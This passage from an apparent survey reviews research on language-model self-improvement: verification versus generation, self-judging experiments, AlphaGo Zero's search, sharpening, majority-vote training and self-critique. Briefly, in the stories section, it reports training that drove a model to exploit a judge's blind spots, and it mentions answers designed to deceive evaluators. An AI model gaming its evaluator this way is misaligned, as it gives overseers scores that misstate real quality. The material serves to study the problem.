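For the good judge this is 24/60, or 0.4. The two measures can differ in sign. If filtering lowers the success rate on one question from 90 to 80 percent and raises it on another from 10 to 25 percent, the gap is +2.5 points but the relative gap is about −0.42. The relative gap is negative because the loss on the first question doubled the model's error rate there.

According to Song and colleagues, a round of training improves the model under three conditions:

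- The answers vary in quality. If the program always takes the most likely fragment, every attempt is the same and the judge has nothing to choose between.
- The judging is informative, which means that the gap is positive.
- The training is faithful, so the new model performs about as well as the reweighted one. If it falls short by at most ε, the improvement is at least the gap minus ε.

The second and third conditions correspond to premises B2 and B3 of the defenders' argument. Even a judge with a negative gap is useful to someone who has a few questions whose answers are known from outside the loop, because they can detect the negative gap and reverse the weights.

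Measuring the gap before any training also avoids the common mistake of attributing unrelated gains to better judgment. When Song and colleagues trained two mid-sized models on the models' own filtered answers, accuracy rose by more than the gap because the models had learned to put their answers in the format the scoring program required.

### The case for easier evaluation

In his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, considered whether people could evaluate research done by AI if AI helped them. He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. Spectators can tell who is winning at football or chess, although few of them play well. Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and a company can assess an employee in a small fraction of the time the work takes.

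His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Two committees reviewing the same paper agree on whether to accept it 77 percent of the time, which is not far above the 62.5 percent expected if each accepted a quarter of the papers at random. They can also agree and be wrong, because they may share a prejudice. Still, reviewers get some signal about a paper's quality for about a hundredth of the effort of writing it.

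Computer science has an exact version of the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which a program can check a proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but no one has proved it. If they do differ, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

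John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the P ≠ NP conjecture shows much less than people think, because NP by definition includes only problems "for which verification is easy". His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

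Readers of the post raised two good objections. One was that a customer who asks for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so, and accept, for example, one without loops or recursion. A judge in a training loop can be equally strict, which, by the arithmetic above, reduces the number of accepted answers without lowering the share of them that are right. The other objection was that Wentworth compares two different tasks, since making up an object with some property isn't the same as answering a given question. It's easy to make a product of two primes, such as 83 times 97, but hard to decide whether a given large number is such a product. A model taking a mathematics test has to answer the question it is given, so it can't choose an easy number.

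Wentworth's point still applies when the generator can choose what to produce and a single hidden flaw spoils the result. He thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, because the author can stick to constructions she understands, while a reviewer has to rule out every possible hole. Leike partly agrees. His exceptions to the claim that judging is easier include forged signatures, encrypted images and inputs designed to deceive the evaluator. He adds that if a reviewer isn't allowed to run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

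That last exception matters more for self-training than Leike's examples do. A closed loop excludes test results, and several of his everyday examples rely on the same kind of feedback, such as a scoreboard or a week of using the phone. He says low-quality products often flood the market when buyers lack such feedback, as with nutritional supplements.

In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike suggests having a second model point out possible bugs, since confirming a bug is easier than finding it. This helps with the bugs the second model finds but, as one of Wentworth's readers remarked about the same proposal, doesn't establish that there are no others. So Leike is right about tasks where the judge can apply an explicit criterion to a given answer or confirm a flaw that someone has located, but Wentworth is right when a good answer must have no flaws at all. In *My AI Model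 Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a wider disagreement to the same issue, suggesting that Paul Christiano's confidence in delegating work to AI depends on verification being generally easy.

### Arithmetic and puzzles

Both sides argued mainly about people judging work done by other people or by machines. The shared-error objection is a reason to expect a model to be worse at judging its own answers.

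Song and colleagues tested this on models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all released in 2023 or 2024. They used versions that had only been pretrained, so that fine-tuning could not confuse the results. Each model gave 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. In one form of judging, the score was the probability the model gave to "Correct". In another, the model reasoned in writing and then gave either a mark from 1 to 10 or a yes-or-no verdict. A third form was a knockout tournament between answers.

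The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set. The smallest models had gaps of zero or less with nearly every form of judging, even though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. Medium and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned in writing before judging, but not always when the program only read off a probability. The gains were modest. For the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters (individual weights), each form of judging that Song and colleagues later combined added between 2.1 and 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all of them added 3.65. The models were also generous judges, and their most common mark out of 10 was 10.

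With some forms of judging, especially when the model reasoned in writing before giving a mark, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that amount. The plain gap showed no such trend, which makes sense if larger models catch a larger share of their mistakes but make fewer of them.

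They then used different models as generator and judge. For a fixed generator, a stronger judge produced a larger gap. For a fixed judge, the gap shrank as the generator got stronger, because a stronger generator's wrong answers look more like right ones and are harder to spot. In the earlier example, this would bring the two acceptance rates closer together. A small model judging a larger one did not always produce a positive gap. The last two results are a problem for any plan in which the generator improves but the judge does not.

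Sudoku ought to be the ideal case. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, uses it as a prime example of a puzzle that takes a long time to solve and is trivial to check. Song and colleagues gave their models 288 puzzles on a small grid, four cells by four, and let them reason in writing both to solve and to check. Here are the results for the Qwen-2 family, in percent for accuracy and in percentage points for the gap:

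| Parameters | Accuracy before judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 8.82 | 16.99 |

Only the models with 70 billion parameters or more improved noticeably, but the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy nearly tripled, to about 26 percent. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' pretraining data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking a Sudoku. They acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. The theory of P and NP could not have predicted these results, because it describes how the work grows as puzzles get larger. It doesn't cover whether a particular model can reliably look along four rows for a repeated digit, and a model that can't do so doesn't benefit from the check being easy.

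Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a simpler test. A model gave several answers to a question, and the researchers scored one at random to measure how well it generated answers. They then showed the model all its answers, asked it to choose the best, and scored the choice. The test covered 14 models, from Phi-3 and Llama-2 up to GPT-4-turbo, on school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and general instructions.

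The models chose answers significantly better than random picking did in only two of more than fifty comparisons, and some did much worse. The largest Llama-2 chat model was right on 42.5 percent of the mathematics problems when the researchers picked an answer at random, and on 36.6 percent when it chose for itself. Adding more examples to the instructions helped a little, but not consistently.

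The title suggests more than these results support. Jiang and colleagues' null hypothesis was that judging is no better than generating, and failing to reject it doesn't show that it is true. GPT-4-turbo went from 93.6 to 94.3 percent on the mathematics problems, a gain far too small to detect with 1,319 questions but about a ninth of the possible improvement. Their four strongest models had small gains on nearly every task. Song and colleagues found the same pattern, with weak models gaining nothing or getting worse and stronger ones gaining a little.

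Training also requires less of a judge than choosing the single best answer. Jiang and colleagues point out that methods such as Self-Rewarding Language Models only need the judge to rank a better answer above a worse one, and they say their results don't count against those methods.

In one of their follow-up tests, they replaced a model's wrong answers with ones that were easier to recognise as wrong. In trivia, the replacements were correct answers to other questions, and in mathematics, they were the model's own wrong numbers multiplied or divided by 100. The models then judged better, and in trivia they did far better than a random pick. So the models can recognise bad answers in general, but have particular trouble with the ones they find plausible. This supports premise E3 of the shared-error objection more directly than the experiments on self-preference do, because the test keeps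 the same judge and changes only where the mistakes come from.

### Recalled facts

Song and colleagues expected judging to add little on factual questions, such as who won a certain election, because a judge cannot recompute the answer as it can with arithmetic. They tested the Qwen-2 family on 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 41 percent correctly, but the gain from judging was below one percentage point for every model and sometimes negative.

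Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate this picture. They compare factual questions to human memory, in which recognising a name is often easier than recalling it. To control what the models had seen, they made up 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences, without showing them any questions. They then asked the models for each fact, whether the correct answer was right, and whether a wrong answer was right.

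All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. A third experiment replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models switched to producing the new answers but still accepted the old ones as well, so for those facts they were worse at judging answers than at producing them.

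Something similar happens with real facts in much larger models. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score 50 percent of the time. When shown scores proposed by someone else, it accepted 80 percent of the true ones and rejected 88 percent of the false ones. If those rates applied to its own answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise the share of right answers from 50 to 87 percent.

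These results probably don't apply to a model judging its own answers. The researchers made up the false scores, whereas a false score the model produced is one it already rated as likely. Jiang and colleagues measured how much easier it is to reject somebody else's mistakes. That difference may explain much of the contrast with Natural Questions, although Song and colleagues also used older and smaller models. Davidson and colleagues left for later work the question of whether a model can use this gap to choose among its own answers.

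Early in learning, a model could verify the invented facts well above chance but almost never produced them. A loop that filters sampled answers can't use that ability, because the sample hardly ever contains the right answer. Something else has to propose it, such as a program that goes through every team in the league.

Longer reasoning also made little difference to how often the large models produced or verified facts correctly, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements. This counts against B2 for recalled facts, at least where the better procedure is just longer reasoning.

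### Stories and health advice

Stories have no correct answer to check against, but most readers find it easier to choose the better of two stories than to write it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same is true of language models. A small Qwen3 model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair, and picked the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, then compared this pick with five other stories written for the same prompt. The pick won more than half of these comparisons even when the small model had only two stories to choose from. It won more often when there were more stories, and the 8-billion-parameter model chose better than the 4-billion-parameter one.

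Since GPT-5.2 served as the standard of quality, this shows only that a small model's judgments agree with a large model's more often than chance. Human comparisons after training provide stronger evidence. Motwani and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with a frozen copy of its original self as the judge. The judge compared stories on one criterion at a time, and every 100 training steps a new criterion was added and received half the weight. After training, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8 percent of the comparisons.

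People wrote the criteria, so some outside information about good stories entered the loop, although no one outside it judged the stories during training. The size of the improvement also depends on how it is evaluated. On one benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2 percent of comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average score than the original model's, 40.0 against 40.8.

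The trained model did better when the judge compared stories in pairs than when it scored each story separately. Its win rate over the original model on a fiction benchmark was 73.9 percent with comparisons and 55.7 percent with scores. In a second set of experiments, on health advice, the two methods did almost equally well, with improvements of 14.6 percent from comparisons and 13.4 percent from scores. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to criteria that are easier to check, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment. However, they based these criteria on the benchmark's own scoring guidelines, which gave the trained model an advantage on the test.

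Their results also bear on Wentworth's worry about answers designed to deceive the evaluator. When they trained a model on marks from a fixed list of criteria, the marks rose steadily, but its stories did not get consistently better than the original model's. When they trained on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Nobody was trying to fool the judge in either case, which suggests that training can produce answers that exploit a judge's blind spots even when no one intends to deceive it.

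## Searching and voting over many attempts

The judges described so far mostly gave one verdict on one answer or one pair of answers. Premise B2 also allows a procedure built from a model to call the model hundreds or thousands of times before settling on an answer. Game-playing programs are the clearest success of this approach.

### Search in board games

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, uses a single neural network. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for every possible move and a value, an estimate of who will win. AlphaGo Zero uses the network to search through possible continuations instead of just playing the most probable move, which would be much like a language model answering in a single pass.

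Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the search as a series of simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and Q is the average value of the positions they reached through it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates Q for each move along the path. A move with a high P gets tried early, but if it leads to positions the network rates poorly, Q falls and later simulations try other moves. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each one.

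For training, the program plays against itself and searches before every move. It then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's value v towards the actual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The sum runs over the possible moves and pulls the network's probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π, so it is a form of distillation. The improved network then guides the next search.

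After 40 days of this training, the network without search was rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75 percent chance of winning. With search, it was rated 5,185, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program. But the network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144. Training had therefore enabled the network to achieve much of the search's strength in a single pass, as B3 requires. The program still played far better with search than without it, which B4 requires for another round.

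The process also went beyond what people already knew. Silver and colleagues trained a second network to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72.

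DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as "its own teacher". The program does teach itself which moves to play, but the rules of the game determine the result, z. If training replaced z with the network's own estimate, v, the term (z − v)² would be zero for every position, and wrong estimates would never be corrected. The search would then favour positions that the network overrates. The rules also determine which position follows each move, so every step in the search is correct. A language model in a closed loop has neither true results nor error-free steps, which is one reason people dispute whether AlphaGo Zero is a good model for amplification.

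### Sharpening

Language models have no scoreboard, but a program can compute the probability that a model gives to any complete answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, base a theory of self-improvement on this number. They accept the data processing inequality and look for gains in knowledge that is hard to extract. A *self-reward* is any score for answers computed from the model alone, and they extend the term "sharpening" to any process that shifts the model towards answers with a higher self-reward. In their theorems, the self-reward of an answer y to a question x is

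log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to the whole answer.

Scoring an answer this way takes little compute, since the program only has to multiply the probabilities of the answer's fragments. Finding the highest-scoring answer is harder, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Huang and colleagues show that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

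Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely fragment at each step, can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent of the time. After A, it chooses evenly between two endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 30 percent. After B, there is only one ending, so that answer has a probability of 40 percent. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses this most likely answer. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding finds the most likely answer if its probability is above one half, so training only needs to raise the probability that far.

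One way to do so is to sample N answers to each question, keep the one with the highest self-reward, and train the model on the answers kept. This works only if the sample usually includes the likeliest answer. Huang and colleagues measure how easily that happens with a *coverage coefficient*, the average over all questions of

1 / π(y* | x)

where y* is the likeliest answer. For a single question, this is the number of tries it takes on average to draw y* once. If y* has a probability of 1/20 on every question, the coefficient is 20, and a sample of 100 answers includes y* more than 99 percent of the time. If the probability is one in a million on just 1 percent of the questions, the coefficient rises to about 10,000.

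Suppose the aim is for a new model to give its predecessor's most likely answer with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, training on the best of N then needs about C/ε samples per question and C/(δε²) in total, where C is the coverage coefficient. The proof assumes that the new model can represent the selected answers. In the worst case, any method that draws the same number of samples for every question needs more samples as C grows. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid this growth, but only for families of models with a suitable structure.

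None of this guarantees that the most likely answer is true. Huang and colleagues call it a "tacit assumption" that this answer is a useful form of hidden knowledge. If the most likely answer is a popular misconception, successful training makes the model repeat it almost every time.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's more likely answers tend to be right, using seven models and six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and college science. Choosing the most likely of 50 samples was more accurate than drawing one at random for every combination of model and test, and often more accurate than greedy decoding too. In some cases, however, choosing from a larger sample was less accurate, both because weak models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right and because each additional token lowers an answer's probability, so the most likely answers were often short ones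 that left out the reasoning.

They then trained on the selected answers in four cases where selection had worked particularly well. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, showed relative gains of 19 percent on the MATH problems, 12 percent on logic puzzles and 2 percent on school arithmetic, compared with greedy decoding before training. These figures come from the best version saved during each training run. If the researchers picked that version by its accuracy, they needed an answer key, so the procedure was not strictly closed.

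### Condorcet's theorem and its limits

The likeliest answer can also have a different conclusion from most of the samples. In the example with A and B, suppose that both answers starting with A end in "12" and the one starting with B ends in "15". The likeliest single answer then ends in 15, but 60 percent of samples end in 12. Voting counts only each answer's conclusion. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, voting generally improved accuracy more than choosing the likeliest answer did.

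In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers and an odd number of voters, each of whom is right with the same probability *p*. It assumes the votes are independent, meaning that knowing whether one voter is right does not help predict whether another is. If *p* is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the number of voters grows. If *p* is below one half, that chance approaches zero.

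Samples from a language model meet the independence condition for each question taken separately, because the program draws every answer afresh. They do not meet it across questions, since every sample comes from the same weights. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and that a model samples the right one with a probability of 0.6 on 70 percent of questions and 0.4 on the rest. A single pass is then right 54 percent of the time, because 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Voting has opposite effects on the two groups:

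| Samples voting | Right on the 70% of questions | Right on the other 30% | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 56% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70% |

If each vote were independent and had a 54 percent chance of being right, accuracy would approach 100 percent as the number of votes grew. Dependence between the votes prevents this, but it is hard to notice. On a randomly chosen question, two samples are both right 30.0 percent of the time, compared with 29.2 percent if they were independent.

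If training makes the model always give the majority answer, its average rises by 16 points, which is a large generation-verification gap. But before training, ten tries at any question would include the right answer more than 99 percent of the time, whereas afterwards no number of tries helps with the 30 percent of questions where the majority is wrong. The defenders are right about the average, but the shared-error objection is correct on those questions.

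Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, work out the two-answer case for models that train on majority votes. Let *ρ* be the probability that one sample is right, and *m* the number of samples. The chance that their vote differs from the result of an unlimited vote is at most

exp(−2*m*(*ρ* − ½)²)

When *ρ* is 0.6 or 0.4, 231 samples are enough to bring this below 1 percent. More samples cannot reduce the share of questions with a wrong majority, because that share does not depend on *m*. A strong wrong majority also looks just like a strong right one, so in general nobody can identify these questions without outside information.

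### Random error and bias in human judgment

Psychologists have found the same division in people. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each used personality-test profiles to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear formula that predicted that person's judgments from the test scores, without using the true diagnoses. On average, the formulas' verdicts correlated 0.31 with the true diagnoses, and the psychologists' own verdicts correlated 0.28. Robyn Dawes did something similar in 1971 with a committee that admitted graduate students. The committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, while those of a formula imitating the committee correlated 0.25.

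Psychologists call this *judgmental bootstrapping*, though it doesn't address whether a source can confirm its own reliability. A formula gives the same result for the same scores, so it removes the effects of tiredness and mood, but it keeps any systematic mistake, such as giving too much weight to one test. In 1974, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported that formulas with random weights did about as well as those modeled on the experts in Goldberg's case and better in Dawes's, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.39 respectively, as long as each weight had the right sign. Much of the advantage therefore came from applying a sensible rule consistently rather than from recovering the experts' finer knowledge.

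Averaging one person's repeated guesses can also improve accuracy. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked them to guess again. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error of the first by about 6.5 percent when the second followed immediately, and by about 16 percent when it came three weeks later. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) asked people to date historical events. Those who simply guessed again gained almost nothing from averaging, while those told to assume their first guess was wrong and think about why gained about 4 percent. In both studies, averaging helped more when the second guess depended less on the first.

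Suppose someone's guesses are too high by *b* on average and vary around that average with a standard deviation of *σ*. The expected squared error of the mean of *n* independent guesses is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

If *b* is 5 and *σ* is 10, this falls from 125 for one guess towards 25 as the number of guesses grows, because averaging removes the random part but leaves the bias unchanged. Bias does more harm under voting than under averaging. On the 30 percent of questions in the earlier example, voting turns a 60 percent chance of error into a certainty.

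### Training on the majority answer

In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues at Google used voting to train PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. The model wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and they trained it on the solutions that reached the most common answer. On GSM8K, training raised the accuracy of a single answer from 56.5 to 73.5 percent, nearly matching the 74.4 percent that the original model had achieved by voting. Voting with the trained model then reached 82.1 percent, which supports B4 for at least one more round.

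*Test-time reinforcement learning* applies the idea to the very questions on which the model will be tested, without showing it the answers. In the original version by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, the model gives 64 answers to a question and the program takes the most common one as the label. An answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. The program trains on 32 of the answers and recomputes the label as the model changes. Here are three of the models, with the percentage of single answers that were right before and after training:

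| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Training also took the model beyond its own starting votes, and Zuo and colleagues write that it "lifts itself up by its own bootstraps". On another mathematics test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was over 20 points more accurate with a single answer after training than with the majority of 16 answers before it. This would be impossible in the two-answer example, where each question stands alone. A real model can apply what it practises on one question to another, and that can turn a wrong majority into a right one. Zuo and colleagues found such carry-over between tests, where a model trained on one also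 improved on the others.

Part of the improvement probably came from the model learning to stop and state a result, a gain in format like the one Song and colleagues found. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 26 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36 percent of those of medium difficulty. If ability were the only limit, it would have done better on the easier ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens, out of an allowed 3,072. After training, it solved 71 percent of them, with answers about a quarter as long.

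Wang and colleagues, whose analysis of voting appears above, found a result that fits this explanation. When they trained a model of the same size that could already follow instructions, it gradually learned to solve most of the problems that its majority vote had got right before training, but it only occasionally solved others.

Zuo and colleagues also ask why the method works on problems as hard as those of AIME 2024, where the majority answer was right only 37 percent of the time at first. They point out that 92 percent of the rewards were still correct because the wrong answers were so scattered. The most common answer made up only 16.6 percent of the total, and when the majority answer used as the label is wrong, any other wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0.

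This explains less than it seems to. Suppose that out of 100 answers to a question, 17 give the same wrong number, 5 are right, and the other 78 are wrong in various ways. The program rewards the 17 and rejects the rest. Its rewards are 78 percent accurate because it correctly rejects the 78, but it still accepts some wrong answers and no right ones, which makes the model worse on that question. Any improvement there has to come from practice on other questions.

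Other evidence suggests that wrong majorities did little harm in some of these tests. On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers worked nearly as well as training on the true ones. But Wang and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who found that models improved even when the rewards were spurious. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the votes were good.

### Later versions

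Wang and colleagues reran test-time reinforcement learning with five small models on six tests, measuring the final model each time rather than the best one reached during training. In their results, accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and test and fell in 4. Training collapsed in the other 3, which is a risk of prolonged training on majority votes. The worst fall was on a mathematics test drawn from MMLU-Pro, where one model's accuracy dropped from 39.5 to 10.9 percent.

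Their own method trains more cautiously on questions where the vote is close, and it matched or beat the best of three older methods in 24 of the 30 combinations. They designed it to limit the damage from unlucky samples and do not claim that it corrects a wrong majority. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) presents a stricter approach that accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the votes to rule answers out. This too helps mainly with weak majorities, because attempts that share a misconception can easily agree strongly.

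Most other successors also depend on how often an answer appears. For example, *TTVS* (2026) keeps the original reward unchanged. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses a separate weakness. When a question has several correct answers, a majority vote rewards only one of them and so trains the model to abandon the rest.

### Voting without a final answer to count

Summaries and stories have no final answer to count, so voting has to work differently. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a model write four responses to each prompt and then compare every pair. The model judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order, which makes 24 verdicts. A response's reward depends on the share of comparisons it wins. The model is also trained as a judge, with each verdict earning +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking from the combined verdicts and −1 if it contradicts that ranking.

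The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on prompts alone, without reference answers. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 52.37 to 59.90 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses to general instructions. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 62.8 percent of comparisons and its stories in 61.5 percent, counting each tie as half a win. These evaluators were not used in training, but they are also language models and may share some of the judge's preferences.

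When Ou and colleagues left out the judge's reward, the win rate on AlpacaEval reached only 54.50 percent, so making the judge more consistent seems to have helped considerably. A method that rewards the model's confidence in its own responses ended at 52.11 percent, no better than the untrained model. This suggests that sharpening a model towards its most likely response helps little when many different responses are good. For summaries, they also tried rewarding word overlap with summaries written by people. The model trained this way wrote summaries about a fifth as long and lost almost every comparison with the self-judged model. An outside signal can therefore be worse than the model's own judgment if it measures the wrong thing.

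Like any majority vote, the reward for consistency discourages verdicts that differ from the judge's usual opinion, even when that opinion is wrong. Earlier research had shown that language models tend to favour longer responses and responses in a particular position, so Ou and colleagues built in corrections for both. When they removed the correction for length, the average summary grew from about 600 fragments to more than 1,000 within a few rounds. When they stopped swapping the order of the responses in each pair, the judge began to favour whichever response came second.

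## Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer

A model can reread a single answer, write down what is wrong with it and try again, whereas a majority vote compares only final answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. Constitutional AI used criticism and revision to make responses less harmful, and later methods use the same steps to make answers more accurate.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the procedure in a general form. One model does everything, with a different instruction at each step:

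1. Answer: the model writes a first draft.
2. Critique: it receives the question and the draft, and writes specific suggestions for improvement.
3. Revise: it receives the question and all the drafts and critiques so far, and writes a new draft.

The program repeats the critique and revision steps up to four times, or until the model finds nothing more to fix. In one example, the model wrote code that summed the numbers from 1 to N by adding them one at a time. In its critique, the model described this as slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the new draft used.

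### What a second look can add

Checking a draft one line at a time is a smaller task than writing the whole thing, and a critique can apply a rule that the model missed in the first draft, such as a word limit. Revising also gives the model more computation to work on the problem. The case against is the shared-error objection, since the same weights produce both the draft and the critique. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one in the first place.

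It might have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it on the first try. Even then, revision helps only if the model fixes more answers than it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes this as a formula. If A is the accuracy before revision, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A)*r* − A*h*

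Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, solved 1,220 of the 1,319 school arithmetic problems in GSM8K on its first attempt. Revision fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers but spoiled 31 of the right ones, a net loss of four. This happened even though *r*, the share of wrong answers fixed, was 27 percent and *h*, the share of right answers spoiled, was only 2.5 percent. The more answers a model gets right at first, the lower *h* must be for revision to help at a given *r*.

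### Flaws a model detects but does not explain

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked whether models can describe the flaws they detect. They used human examples to train models to summarise one aspect of a passage, predict whether a summary has flaws, and write critiques. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

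They then measured three abilities on the same scale, the quality of the resulting answers:

- Generating: the average quality of a single answer.
- Discriminating: the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own score for flaws.
- Critiquing: the quality of the better of two answers when the model criticises both and a person decides which critique is more serious.

The models were better at discriminating between good and bad answers, and at critiquing answers, than at generating them, except on tasks they could not do at all. On summaries, however, they were worse at critiquing than at discriminating, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. The same happened on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a formula. On addition and reading comprehension, the models were better at critiquing than at discriminating.

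Saunders and colleagues conclude that models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words. They also mention a less interesting explanation for the summaries, that a model might recognise the writing style of someone who tends to write poor ones. Either way, a written critique can contain less information than a bare score, so it is worth producing only if it leads to a better revision.

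Only large models improved their summaries by revising them. A critique helped when the program sampled several and kept the one the model rated most helpful. But asking the model for eight revisions without a critique, and keeping the one it scored highest, may have worked better.

### How correct answers inflated the early gains

Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine produced large improvements on most of their seven tasks. The share of GPT-4's dialogue responses that won a comparison rose from 25.4 to 74.6 percent, but its accuracy in mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. The gain in mathematics was small because the critiques rarely identified errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94 percent of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above five points.

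Other researchers had reported larger gains in reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that these experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop. If the first answer was right, the program kept it, and the model revised only wrong answers. That sets *h* to zero in Zhang's formula, so revision could not lower accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with and without the key, allowing up to two revisions. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

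| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised twice, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

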